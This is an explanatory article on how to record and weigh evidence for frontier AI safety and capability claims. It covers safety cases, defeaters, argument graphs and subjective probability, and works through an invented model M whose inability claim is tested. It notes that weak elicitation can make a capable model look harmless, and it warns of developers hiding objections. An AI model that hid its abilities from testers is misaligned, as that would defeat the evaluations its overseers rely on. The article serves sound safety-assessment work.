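# Recording Evidence for Safety and Capability Claims: Explicit Reasons or a Single Probability

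## Two ways to record the evidence for a claim

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, then state that a model is safe to release or that it cannot do some harmful thing. The evidence usually includes test results, objections from critics, answers to those objections, and findings from outsiders who ran their own tests. Someone has to record all of it in a form that another person can check.

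One way to record the evidence for a claim is to write out each reason for and against it, note what each reason bears on, and apply rules to decide whether the claim still stands. The other is to turn all the evidence into a single probability that the claim is true. Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries have used both methods for decades, sometimes on the same system, and AI researchers have recently started using them too.

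A *safety claim* states that using a system in a specified way will not cause unacceptable harm. For example, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". A *capability claim* states only what a system can or cannot do, for instance that a model cannot break into a well-defended computer network without help. Establishing one kind of claim does not establish the other, because a model that can break into networks may still be safe to release behind good safeguards, and a model that cannot may do harm in some other way.

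An *inability argument* bases a safety claim on a capability claim: the system is safe with respect to a particular harm because it lacks the ability to cause it. Barrett and colleagues contrast this with a control argument (the system has the ability, but safeguards stop it from doing the harm) and a trustworthiness argument (the system has the ability, but people can trust it not to do the harm). A single clean success refutes the claim that a model cannot do something, while failures support that claim only to the extent that testers tried to bring out the model's full ability. This effort, called *elicitation*, can include better instructions, tools or repeated attempts. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless.

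### What a safety case contains

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the standard definition from safety engineering, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". British nuclear inspectors work from the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which uses the term for all the documents an operator produces to demonstrate safety. The inspectors expect to find "the trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence" in those documents.

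For example, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) starts a case for an insulin pump with the claim that the pump "is adequately safe for routine use". One note identifies the pump by its design document, another defines "adequately safe" (the maker has reduced the risk from every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable), and a third defines "routine use" by pointing to the user's guide. The strategy is to deal with each known hazard in turn, which gives three *subclaims*, smaller statements offered in support of the main one. Each says that the maker has adequately addressed one risk: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, or infection. The subclaims are split further until a test report or an analysis can support each part directly. Hawkins stresses that the purpose of the case is to find out whether the top claim holds, and that writing the claim down does not mean assuming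 it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the parts more exact names. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and checking such cases. Its unit is a block, in which one reasoning step leads from one or more subclaims to a parent claim. A block may also carry a *sideclaim*, a condition that must hold for the step to be sound. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a sideclaim is logically just another premise, but they list it separately because the remaining doubt often lies in such conditions.

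Evidence usually enters an Assurance 2.0 case in two steps. One claim reports a measurement, and a second interprets it. For example, engineers might measure how much of a program's code their tests exercised, then claim that the program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines. The sideclaim for the second step might be that they measured the code the machine executes rather than the source text. If they measured the wrong thing, the figure could be accurate but the interpretation would be unsupported. The gap between the steps matters a great deal for AI, because a model can fail every test and still be able to do the task. The natural sideclaim for moving from "the model failed every test" to "the model cannot do the task" is that elicitation was adequate.

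Barrett and colleagues take their cyber claim from an earlier template for an AI safety case, where it rests on two subclaims. One is that the system would not give attackers extra help with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The other is that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches evidence directly to the subclaim about novel attacks, without explaining why the evidence supports it. The objection is fair, because readers need to see that reasoning to challenge it.

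They also object more broadly to how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case. In other industries, the case develops with the system from early design to decommissioning. They say AI researchers often start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing bad, whereas nobody would call an aircraft safe merely because it did not crash in testing. This objection applies especially to inability arguments, which rely heavily on tests of a finished model.

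### Probability as a degree of belief

The probability that a model can do a task is a *subjective probability*, a measure of how strongly a person believes the claim. It is not a frequency over many trials, because the model either can do the task or cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the classic account in terms of bets: your probability for a claim is 0.8 if you regard 80 pence as the fair price, to buy or to sell, of a ticket that pays one pound if the claim is true. These prices are consistent if they follow the rules of probability. If you instead price two mutually exclusive outcomes at 30 and 40 pence, but "one or the other" at only 60, an opponent can sell you the two separate tickets for 70 pence, buy the combined one from you for 60, and keep 10 pence whatever happens. When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule determines how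 much the probability should change. Consistent beliefs can still be absurd, so philosophers also ask whether beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the claims a person assigns probability 0.9 turn out to be true.

Bloomfield and Rushby define *confidence* in a claim as the assessor's subjective probability that it is true, and *doubt* as one minus that probability. They insist that these are judgements, preferably ones that several assessors reach together. A measured failure rate can inform these judgements but cannot replace them.

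### A probability inside a claim and a probability about it

The sentence "we are 95% sure that this system fails less than once in 10,000 uses" contains two probabilities. The failure rate is a property of the system and doesn't depend on anyone's assessment. The 95% is the assessors' confidence, which would change if they read another test report. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose past predictions of sun came true 19 times in 20. That record describes the forecasting and is separate from the forecast, even when the forecast itself mentions a probability.

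*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows both ways of recording evidence in one calculation. A safety system that acts only on demand handles 4,602 demands without a failure. Statistically, this justifies 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. More failure-free demands would raise confidence in the same claim. The result assumes that the testers notice every failure and that the test demands resemble real ones. An assessor who is unsure of either assumption should be less than 99% confident, and how much less is largely a matter of expert judgement.

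An assessor can also make a weaker claim in order to be more confident in it. This happened in the early 1990s with the software for the primary protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The original requirement was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted the weaker figure. Later testing supported it with high confidence. But Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody could say clearly how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be.

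The omission can matter more than the failure rate does. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, work out the worst case. Let y be the failure rate in the claim and x the doubt about the claim. With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the chance of failure on the next use is at most y. With probability x the claim is false, and for all the assessor has stated, the system might then fail every time. The overall chance of failure is therefore at most

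(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

For a rate of one in 10,000 held with 95% confidence, this comes to 0.05 + 0.0001 − 0.000005, or about one in 20. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% doubt. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and an assessor who has watched the system work many times without failing can justify a much lower figure. But a person who hears "one in 10,000" and forgets the 95% may underestimate the risk by a factor of up to 500.

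Bloomfield and Rushby call an assessment *internal* when the probability is part of the claim, so the argument must include a justification for the number. They call it *external* when the claim is a plain statement, such as "the system is correct", and the assessor separately attaches a degree of belief to it. Barrett and colleagues add an indirect route, in which a developer follows an engineering standard that already ties procedures to failure rates. Such standards exist for car and aircraft makers but not for the most advanced AI models. The claim in the example below is a plain statement, so any probability attached to it is external.

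### The example of model M

Take an invented model, M, and the claim that M cannot do a certain dangerous task unaided. The evidence arrives in this order:

1. The developer's testers set M the task in a series of tests, and M fails every one.
2. A critic objects that the testers did not bring out M's full ability.
3. An audit of the testing finds that the elicitation was mostly sound.
4. An outside tester reports that M succeeded once.
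5. It turns out that this tester had supplied the missing step.

These entries bear on different things. The critic accepts that M failed the tests and has no evidence that M can do the task, but objects to inferring "cannot" from "failed". The audit answers the critic only in part, because its finding is qualified by "mostly". The outside success looks like direct evidence against the claim itself. The discovery about the missing step shows that M had help, whereas the claim is about what M can do unaided. It does not show that the tester misreported what M produced. What M can do with help is a different question, and for some dangers a more pressing one.

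An assessor who records reasons writes down all five entries and links each to whatever it supports or attacks. Engineers call the attacking entries *defeaters*, meaning reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. An assessor who uses a single probability starts with a probability that M cannot do the task and revises it as each entry arrives.

### Where the methods come from

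The practice of writing out reasons owes most to two philosophers. One of them, Stephen Toulmin, argued in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that formal logic, which recognised only premises and conclusions, had too few parts to describe how people actually argue. In his best-known example, the claim that Harry is a British subject is supported by the fact that he was born in Bermuda. A general rule, which Toulmin called a warrant, connects the two: people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The scheme also includes the grounds for the rule, exceptions to it, and a word such as "presumably" that marks the strength of the conclusion. According to Hawkins, every notation now in use for safety arguments builds on this scheme.

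The American philosopher John Pollock asked how good reasons can weaken. If a wall looks red, you have a reason to believe it is red, but that reason weakens when you learn that a red lamp is shining on the wall, even though you have learned nothing about the wall's colour. His *Knowledge and Justification* (1974) popularised terms that safety engineers still use for different kinds of defeat, and between 1980 and 2000 computer scientists and logicians built dozens of formal systems for this kind of reasoning.

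The use of a single probability comes from the work of Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who developed a mathematical theory of degrees of belief between the 1920s and the 1950s. Software engineers were slow to accept this approach. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright recall experts who insisted that software fails systematically, so talk of its reliability was meaningless. Engineers eventually accepted the reply that although a fault may always be present in the program, nobody knows which inputs will trigger it or when those inputs will occur.

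Safety cases came out of British accidents. *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, in Nuclear Engineering International, recounts how the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate. Feakins and colleagues date the safety case's formal introduction in the nuclear industry to 1965. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, explained why safety cases came into wider use in *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996). He begins with Hartley Colliery, where in 1862 a broken beam blocked the only shaft and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later the law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. After the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in 1974 and the toxic release at Seveso in Italy in 1976, regulations of 1984 instead required manufacturers to identify their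 own major hazards and demonstrate, in a safety case, that they had them under control. Cullen reasoned that major accidents often come from several factors coinciding, and that the same combination is unlikely to occur twice.

The destruction of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988 killed 167 people. The rules that followed in 1992 went further than those of 1984 by requiring the regulator to accept an installation's safety case before anyone could lawfully operate it. Their effect is hard to judge. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found that managers broadly favoured the regulations, but only nine of the 21 companies surveyed reported a direct influence on their safety management, and managers could not separate any effect on accidents from other causes. A safety case can also fail,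 as in an example Hawkins cites. Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers".

The first calls for software safety cases to state confidence explicitly also came in British nuclear regulation. The existing rule was that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. After Sizewell B, an official study group discussed adding a second principle, that assessors should be as confident as reasonably practicable that the system meets the required level. Bishop and colleagues reported that nobody had taken up the suggestion by 2011.

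## The kinds of reason a record can hold

In practice, it matters which part of an argument an objection attacks. Finding a flaw in the developer's tests of model M does not show that M can do the dangerous task, but watching M do it unaided does.

### Toulmin's parts of an argument

Toulmin used the word *data* for the facts a person offers to support a claim, such as Harry's birth in Bermuda. *Backing* is whatever supports the warrant, here British nationality law. A *rebuttal* is a circumstance that defeats the conclusion even though the data are correct. For example, Harry's parents might both have been foreigners, or he might since have become an American citizen.

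Challenging each of these parts has a different effect. If Harry's birth certificate turns out to be a forgery, his nationality is unknown until his family finds another record of his birth. If the law has changed, the argument fails for everyone born in Bermuda and needs a new warrant. If Harry's parents were foreigners, the rule still holds for other people but gives no reason to think that Harry is British. *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments* (Jarzębowicz and Wardziński, 2015) applies the scheme to safety cases and concludes that an argument has to address both backing and rebuttals, because a step holds only if the backing is true and the rebuttals are false.

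Toulmin's rebuttals cover two different situations, however. If Harry's parents were foreigners, he might still be a British subject for some other reason. If he has become an American citizen, that is a reason to think he is not British. Pollock gave these two kinds of objection separate names.

### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to believe that the claim is false. Suppose you think a wall is red because it looks red, and the decorator tells you that she painted it white this morning. She has not disputed your evidence, since the wall does look red. You could answer her by showing that she meant another wall, or by finding stronger evidence that this one is red. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends answering such objections with negated subclaims. For example, if camera failure in fog would make a drone unsafe, the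 developer can add the subclaim that the camera does not fail in fog and support it with tests.

An *undercutting defeater* attacks the connection between the evidence and the claim. In 1987 Pollock defined it as a reason to deny that the evidence would be as it is only if the claim were true. For example, a wall looks red under a red lamp whatever its colour. You could answer the objection by showing that the lamp was off when you looked. If it was on, the wall's appearance no longer supports the claim that it is red, but this does not show that the claim is false. Separate evidence, such as a tin of red paint beside the wall, still counts.

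An *undermining defeater* attacks the evidence or a premise. Suppose you believe the wall is red only because a friend told you so, and you then learn that she has never been to the house. You no longer have a good reason to think the wall is red. But nothing is wrong with the inference from "looks red" to "is red", so one reliable observation, such as going to look yourself, would restore the argument.

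According to Jarzębowicz and Wardziński, Kelly brought Pollock's two types, rebutting and undercutting, into the review of safety cases, and Goodenough and colleagues later added undermining. Their addition is part of *eliminative argumentation*, a method that builds confidence in a claim by listing the reasons to doubt it and removing them.

Jarzębowicz and Wardziński give an example in which all three types bear on one argument. A developer claims that a software function works correctly because it passed tests covering all its requirements. The test report may be wrong because the testing process is unreliable, which would undermine the evidence. The test method may be too weak to show that the function works, which would undercut the inference. Or operators may have reported errors that nobody fixed, which would rebut the claim. The developer needs to answer the first with evidence that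 the testing process is sound, the second with a justification of the method, and the third with a check that no known errors remain.

Grigorova and Maibaum, whose list Jarzębowicz and Wardziński adopt, divide undercutting further into three types: the rule is invalid, the rule is valid but the argument misuses it, or the rule does not apply in this case. The split is reasonable because the repairs differ. An invalid rule must be replaced in every argument that uses it, while a rule that does not apply in this case may still work in others.

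### The types in the model M example

The critic's objection (entry 2) is an undercut, because it attacks only the inference from failure to inability. If the objection succeeds, nobody knows whether M can do the task.

The audit (entry 3) rebuts the critic's claim that elicitation was inadequate. When a reply defeats an objection, the original argument recovers, which logicians call *reinstatement*. Here the argument recovers only partially.

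The outside tester's report (entry 4) directly rebuts the claim about M. If the report stands, it is positive evidence that M can do the task.

The discovery about the missing step (entry 5) undercuts that report, which removes the evidence against the claim without adding any evidence for it.

Nothing in the example undermines the developer's evidence. A discovery that the scoring program had marked correct answers as failures, for example, would undermine it.

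### How Assurance 2.0 stores objections

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the five kinds of block in an Assurance 2.0 argument. A concretion block makes a vague claim precise. A substitution block replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, for instance by moving from a design to the finished product. A decomposition block divides a claim into parts, a calculation block works out one value from others, and an evidence incorporation block connects the lowest claims to observations.

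If a developer argues that a system is safe because it handles each hazard on a list, the block's sideclaim is that the list contains every hazard and that the argument considers them both singly and in combination. Evidence of a careful hazard analysis might support this sideclaim. Toulmin would have treated an omitted hazard or combination as a possible exception, but here the developer has to justify in advance the claim that nothing was omitted.

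An assessor who doubts part of the argument attaches a defeater node to it. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), a defeater can point at anything in the argument, including another defeater. It contains its own claim, which can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Someone later investigates the doubt and attaches a smaller argument that confirms or refutes it.

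Their example is a newly installed electric light. The top claim is that the light works, supported by evidence that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order, with a sideclaim that these three checks are enough. The defeater to the sideclaim is that any of the parts might work today and fail soon. Investigation shows that the bulb has a long life, but nobody has yet addressed the switch or the wiring. The sideclaim therefore lacks support, and so does the top claim. The developers learn that the case needs to cover future failures.

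Assurance 2.0 does not label defeaters as rebutting, undercutting or undermining, though a reader can usually work out the type from a defeater's wording and the node it points at. The type makes little difference to the verdict, because a confirmed defeater normally makes the claim *unsupported*, not false. Bloomfield and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a defeater may call a claim into question without exactly contradicting it. An author who means an exact contradiction has to mark the node as an *exact defeater*, which can make the claim false, as can evidence that contradicts the claim it was meant to support. A reader who sees only that a claim is unsupported has to open the defeater to learn whether someone has found the claim to be wrong or has only raised a question about it.

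An Assurance 2.0 case for model M would link the critic's objection to the sideclaim that elicitation was adequate and put the audit in the smaller argument beneath the objection. It would link the outside tester's report to the claim about M, and the discovery about the missing step to the report.

Other notations store the type more directly. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists the labels of eliminative argumentation: R for rebutting, UM for undermining and UC for undercutting. In the Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw safety cases, a challenge is a special arrow that can point at a box or at the link between two boxes, so an undercut can point at the step it attacks.

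### How LARA stores objections

Assurance 2.0 relies on people to judge whether each step is sound. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) moves some of that work to a program. Its language, LARA, is for research claims in general, and He and Liu expect both people and AI agents to write in it. An author declares claims, evidence, reasoning steps and objections, and the program checks them against fixed rules.

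Each piece of evidence has a kind (observed, attested, assumed or certified), a provenance tag, which might record that an AI ran the experiment, and a reference to its source, such as a row in a table. A claim pairs an English sentence with a formal version of it, and a person signs to confirm that the two match. The checker cannot verify this match or the accuracy of the evidence.

Every reasoning step must follow a scheme from a policy that the author cannot change. Each scheme lists *critical questions*, some of them mandatory. In He and Liu's main example, a new method has an accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.71 for an older one, and the author claims that the new method is better on a particular kind of data. The scheme for controlled experiments requires the author to show that assignment was random, that the sample was large enough and that the effect holds on other data. If an argument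 leaves one of these questions unanswered, the checker rejects the whole program and reports which one. The author can omit the argument, but the claim then has the status *gap*, which means that no complete argument supports it.

LARA has a form of attack for each type of defeater, with strict conditions on its use:

- A rebuttal targets the conclusion of an argument, and the policy must list the two conclusions as contrary.
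- An undermining attack targets a piece of evidence and must establish something contrary to it.
- An undercut targets a step and must establish an exception that the policy lists for that kind of step.

For controlled experiments, one such exception is a shift in the data. The record in the example includes an experiment in which the new method's advantage disappeared after such a shift. Recording the experiment does not by itself affect the claim. Once the author declares it as an undercut, the claim that the method is better loses its only supporting argument, although He and Liu stress that this does not prove the claim false. The statement that 0.71 is less than 0.74 still stands, because the arithmetic is a deductive step and nobody can undercut it. The checker also rejects the program if two complete arguments contradict each other and the author has not declared the conflict as an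 attack, which makes it harder to leave an awkward result in the record without consequences.

A policy for inability claims could make "was elicitation adequate?" a mandatory question. The developer of model M would then have to address the critic's objection before the argument could enter the record, which seems better than waiting for a critic to raise it. Someone would still have to decide whether a "mostly sound" audit answers the question.

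The drawback is that the policy's writers must foresee every exception. A critic with a good but unanticipated objection cannot enter it as an undercut until someone revises the policy, whereas in Assurance 2.0 the critic could attach a vague doubt immediately. This could seriously limit the method's use for AI models, because people keep finding new ways to bring out a model's abilities. He and Liu's case studies cover the review of experiments, a debate in the philosophy of mathematics and a proof that loses an axiom, so it is unclear how well the method suits safety cases.

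### Whether objections stay in the finished record

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that by the end of an assessment, developers should have either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a *residual doubt*, which they knowingly leave in place because it poses little risk. The result is a positive argument for the top claim. Barrett and colleagues apply this rule to frontier AI. They consider a safety case incomplete, and its top claim unsupported, if any potential defeater is unresolved.

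The rule has an engineering rationale. A confirmed objection to a safety argument may mean that the system is unsafe, so the developers should fix the system or the argument instead of weighing the objection against the evidence on the other side. Formal theories of defeasible reasoning specify what to conclude when reasons conflict. Bloomfield and colleagues want such conflicts resolved before anybody signs off the case, so they accept active defeaters only during development or review.

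Residual doubts are the exception, and Bloomfield and Rushby limit them by severity. Developers must eliminate or reduce any doubt whose risk is above the threshold for concern. Smaller doubts may remain if their combined risk is acceptable. For example, an automated check may leave some questions for people to settle by hand, and ten of those might be tolerable where a hundred would not be.

Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for argument structures review and assessment*, have assessors rate an argument using Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets them put some weight on a claim and some on its negation, and leave the rest uncommitted. Counter-evidence can therefore stay in a finished case and count against the claim. If nobody had discovered the missing step in the model M example, the outside tester's success would lower the rating of the claim that M cannot do the task. Bloomfield and Rushby's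 rule would instead keep the case open until the developer had explained the success, withdrawn the claim or changed it.

The disagreement concerns unresolved objections, since answered ones can stay visible in Assurance 2.0. In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and colleagues explain that a refuted defeater no longer affects the argument, but developers can keep it as commentary for later readers with the same doubt. When a defeater turns out to be right and developers revise the case, they can mark the defeater as addressed, and the software then treats it as a comment. The old objection may be hard to follow once the argument around it has changed, so Bloomfield and colleagues recommend adding a note on the original problem and how the developers solved it. All of this is optional in the 2024 report, but *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) says that developers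 should record defeaters and their resolution to avoid repeating work and to help reviewers.

Eliminative argumentation treats answered objections, called resolved defeaters, as a source of confidence in a claim. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of resolved defeaters beside the total, so a case that has resolved three of its four defeaters scores 3|4. The method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds.

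Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the strongest argument for recording all challenges and responses, including arguments that reviewers rejected. After reviewing 46 papers, they concluded that much of the insight from earlier reviews is lost without such a record. They propose a separate card for each defeater, or objection, giving its source, the part of the case it affects, the reasoning behind it, its status and any remaining risk. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers leave out or misclassify objections to make a case look stronger.

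That danger weakens the case for insisting on a purely positive argument, especially for inability claims. Aircraft developers can respond to a sound objection by changing the aircraft, but developers who claim that a finished AI model cannot do something can only test further, narrow the claim or give it up. If none of these options appeals to them, they may be tempted to call an awkward result a residual doubt. Recording the objection and their answer does not remove the temptation, but it lets outsiders see what the developers did.

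### Whether assessors agree on the type

The evidence on this point is thin and not very encouraging. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński reviewed a published safety case for an infusion pump, whose safety part had more than 600 elements. The reviewer started with the five-type list and had to assign a type to every defeater. The review found 127 defeaters, but the list was too general to help find them, and searching without it worked better. Sorting the defeaters was also "problematic", particularly for those about inference rules. A situation in which a claim fails looks like counter-evidence, but closer analysis may show that an inference rule is incomplete for that context, which makes the defeater an undercut. Only one person assigned the types, so the review cannot show how often two assessors would agree.

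One difficulty is that an objection's type depends on how someone writes down the argument. If the record for model M moves straight from "M failed every test" to "M cannot do the task", the critic attacks that step, and the objection is an undercut. If the record also lists "elicitation was adequate" as a sideclaim, the critic is denying a stated premise, which looks like undermining. The type of the reply about the missing step varies in the same way. It undercuts a report that M succeeded, but would undermine a report that M succeeded *unaided*. Two assessors could therefore both understand the objection and still label it differently.

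One of Gohar and colleagues' cards shows the same ambiguity. The claim is that a drone's detection system reliably identifies all nearby airborne hazards, and the argument assumes that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. The defeater is that badly calibrated sensors can reinforce one another's errors, so that the drone misses obstacles. The card lists the defeater's type as "evidence validity". In Pollock's terms, the objection undercuts the inference from several sensors to reliable detection. But it is also a rebuttal, because the developers saw the problem in real flights, which is evidence that the claim is false.

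Some of these disagreements do little harm. An undercut and an undermining defeater both leave the claim open, so confusing them mostly affects who has to repair what. Confusing either with a rebuttal is worse. A reader who mistakes the critic's objection to model M for a rebuttal will conclude that M can do the dangerous task, when the critic has shown only that the tests did not settle the question. A reader who mistakes the outside tester's report for an undercut or an undermining defeater will treat evidence of a dangerous ability as a complaint about method. A record should therefore state what each objection asserts and which part of the argument it attacks, whatever its label. Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters do not do even this and amount to "Unless it doesn't work."

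## Deciding from the recorded reasons whether a claim stands

Once assessors have recorded the reasons for and against a claim, they must decide whether it stands. If they rely on judgement, two people may reach different verdicts from the same record. Logicians have devised procedures that give everyone the same verdict, provided they agree on which reasons attack which.

### Attack graphs and the grounded procedure

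Many of these procedures build on *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), which represents a dispute as a graph. Each argument is a point, and an arrow runs from each argument to every argument it attacks. The graph leaves out what the arguments are about and how strong they are. An undercut gives a one-way arrow. A rebuttal usually gives arrows in both directions, because two arguments with contradictory conclusions each count against the other.

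The most cautious way to read such a graph is the *grounded* procedure:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers you have all rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and leave the remaining arguments undecided.

Dung illustrates the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best" with a quarrel between citizens of two countries at war. One says that his government cannot negotiate because the other government does not recognise it. The other replies that his government does not recognise hers either. Each argument attacks the other, so the procedure has no unattacked argument to start from and leaves both undecided. Then the first speaker adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would excuse his own for not recognising it. Nothing attacks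 this remark, so the procedure accepts it, rejects the reply it attacks, and then accepts the opening argument.

A set S of arguments *defends* an argument A if each attacker of A has an attacker in S. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. F(∅) contains the arguments that nothing attacks, F(F(∅)) adds the arguments they defend, and so on. Adding arguments to S never removes any from F(S), so the accepted set only grows, and in a finite graph it stops growing after at most as many rounds as there are arguments. The final set is the *grounded extension*.

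Dung also defined bolder readings. A *preferred extension* is a largest possible set of arguments that do not attack each other and that together answer every attack on them. Suppose there is one argument that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and another that he was not because he was a Republican. Each argument forms its own preferred extension, so a reader could adopt either one. The grounded extension contains neither. This cautious reading seems right for safety claims, since nobody should be able to pick the convenient side of an unresolved conflict.

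### LARA's four statuses

A graph gives a verdict on each argument, whereas the reader wants one on the claim. LARA, the language for research claims that He and Liu designed, collects all the complete arguments for a claim, runs the grounded procedure and reports one of four statuses:

- *Justified*: the procedure accepts at least one argument for the claim.
- *Contested*: it accepts none, but leaves at least one undecided.
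- *Defeated*: arguments for the claim exist, and the procedure rejects them all.
- *Gap*: the record contains no complete argument for the claim.

It helps to distinguish a defeated claim from one with a gap, because a defeated claim leaves its author with an objection to answer, while a gap means the argument still has to be finished.

He and Liu illustrate this with a paper on pruning, which makes language models smaller by cutting parts out. They composed a round of reviews and a reply, and ran the checker after each. The benchmark claim goes from justified to defeated when a reviewer disputes the test protocol and a replication gives a conflicting result, then back to justified when the authors answer both. A claim about why the method works starts as a gap because the authors ran the relevant experiment only once and reported nothing about variation between runs. It becomes justified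 when they supply that evidence and complete the argument. A claim about memory use stays defeated because the authors never answer an objection to it.

Gaps may be common in practice. In an exploratory study of 60 claims from existing research records, He and Liu found 48 gaps, nine justified claims, three defeated ones and none contested. A machine encoded the claims in a single pass that no one had yet reviewed, and the policy was strict, so the figures describe those encodings better than the underlying research. The study found only three valid attacks, and if research records rarely contain objections, a procedure that depends on recorded objections will rarely defeat a claim.

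The checker verifies that every argument is complete under the policy, that every attack is of a permitted kind, and that the reported status follows from them. He and Liu proved that the status computed from the graph always agrees with a direct reading of the declared arguments and attacks. None of this shows that the claim is true or that the policy's questions are the right ones. A justified claim may also face a decisive objection that nobody has declared.

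A policy can quarantine a kind of evidence, such as unverified statements by an AI system, and the checker then removes every argument that uses it. Removing an argument that attacks a claim could make the claim look justified. To prevent this, LARA publishes a fifth verdict, *evidence-blocked*, for any claim whose status might depend on the removed material.

### The statuses of the claim about model M

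The claim is that model M cannot do the dangerous task unaided. After entry 1, the record contains only the argument from the failed tests. No other argument attacks it, so the claim is justified.

Entry 2, the critic's objection, undercuts the step from "M failed" to "M cannot". The arrow runs only from the objection to the test argument, because the failed tests do not show that the critic is wrong about how hard the testers tried. The procedure accepts the objection and rejects the test argument, so the claim is defeated.

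Entry 3 is the audit of the testing. The procedure accepts the audit, rejects the critic's objection and reinstates the test argument, which makes the claim justified again. This result depends on a one-way arrow from the audit to the objection. Because the two conflict about elicitation, the graph's author could equally draw arrows in both directions. The procedure would then leave the audit, the objection and the test argument undecided, and the claim would be contested. The one-way arrow is defensible if the auditors examined the testing and the critic only voiced a suspicion, but it is still the author's judgement about strength. The graph also loses the qualification "mostly", since the audit either defeats the objection or does not.

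The outside tester concluded (entry 4) that M can do the task, so the tester's report and the test argument attack each other. Nothing else attacks the report, and the audit does not bear on it. The procedure leaves both arguments undecided, so the claim is contested.

Entry 5, the discovery that the tester supplied the missing step, undercuts the report. Nothing attacks the discovery, so the procedure accepts it and rejects the report. Both attackers of the test argument have now failed, so the claim is justified.

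The table also shows the verdicts under two variations. In one, the reported success outranks the failed tests. In the other, an assessor judges each claim true, false or unsupported, using the rules of Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0.

| After entry | Grounded procedure | If the reported success outranks the failed tests | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. M fails every test | justified | justified | true |
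| 2. Critic doubts the elicitation | defeated | defeated | unsupported |
| 3. Audit finds it mostly sound | justified | justified | true |
| 4. Outsider reports a success | contested | defeated | unsupported |
| 5. M had help | justified | justified | true |

Under Assurance 2.0, raising a defeater against a claim makes the claim unsupported until someone investigates and refutes the defeater. Every claim that rests on an unsupported claim is also unsupported. A claim that rests on a false subclaim is unsupported too, because a bad argument for a claim does not show that the claim is false. Assurance 2.0 therefore gives the same verdict after entries 2 and 4, while the grounded procedure distinguishes an argument that has lost from one that is deadlocked.

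The verdict after entry 4 also depends on exact wording. He and Liu compare two pairs of findings about pruning that seem to disagree. The findings in one pair concern the same model and test conditions, so they contradict each other and both are contested. In the other pair the conditions differ, so no attack arises and both findings are justified. Similarly, if the outside tester had reported from the start that M succeeded *with help*, the report would never have conflicted with a claim about what M can do unaided. The final record should therefore contain a second claim, supported by entries 4 and 5 together, that M can do the task when someone supplies the missing step.

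### Giving some reasons priority

In Dung's graph all attacks count equally, as they do in LARA once an attack has passed the checker. ASPIC+, a widely used framework for structured arguments, lets users give some premises or rules priority over others. An attack then fails if the attacking argument is weaker than its target.

If the record's author ranks a reported success above failed tests, then after entry 4 the report's attack on the test argument succeeds and the test argument's attack on the report fails, so the claim is defeated instead of contested. If the author ranks the long series of tests above one unconfirmed report, the claim is justified. The same four entries can therefore leave the claim contested, defeated or justified.

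For an inability claim, there is good reason to rank a credible success above failed attempts, since the failures may only reflect weak elicitation. A developer who ranks its own failed tests higher is assuming much of what it set out to show. Anyone who ranks one piece of evidence above another should therefore record the reason, so that critics can challenge it.

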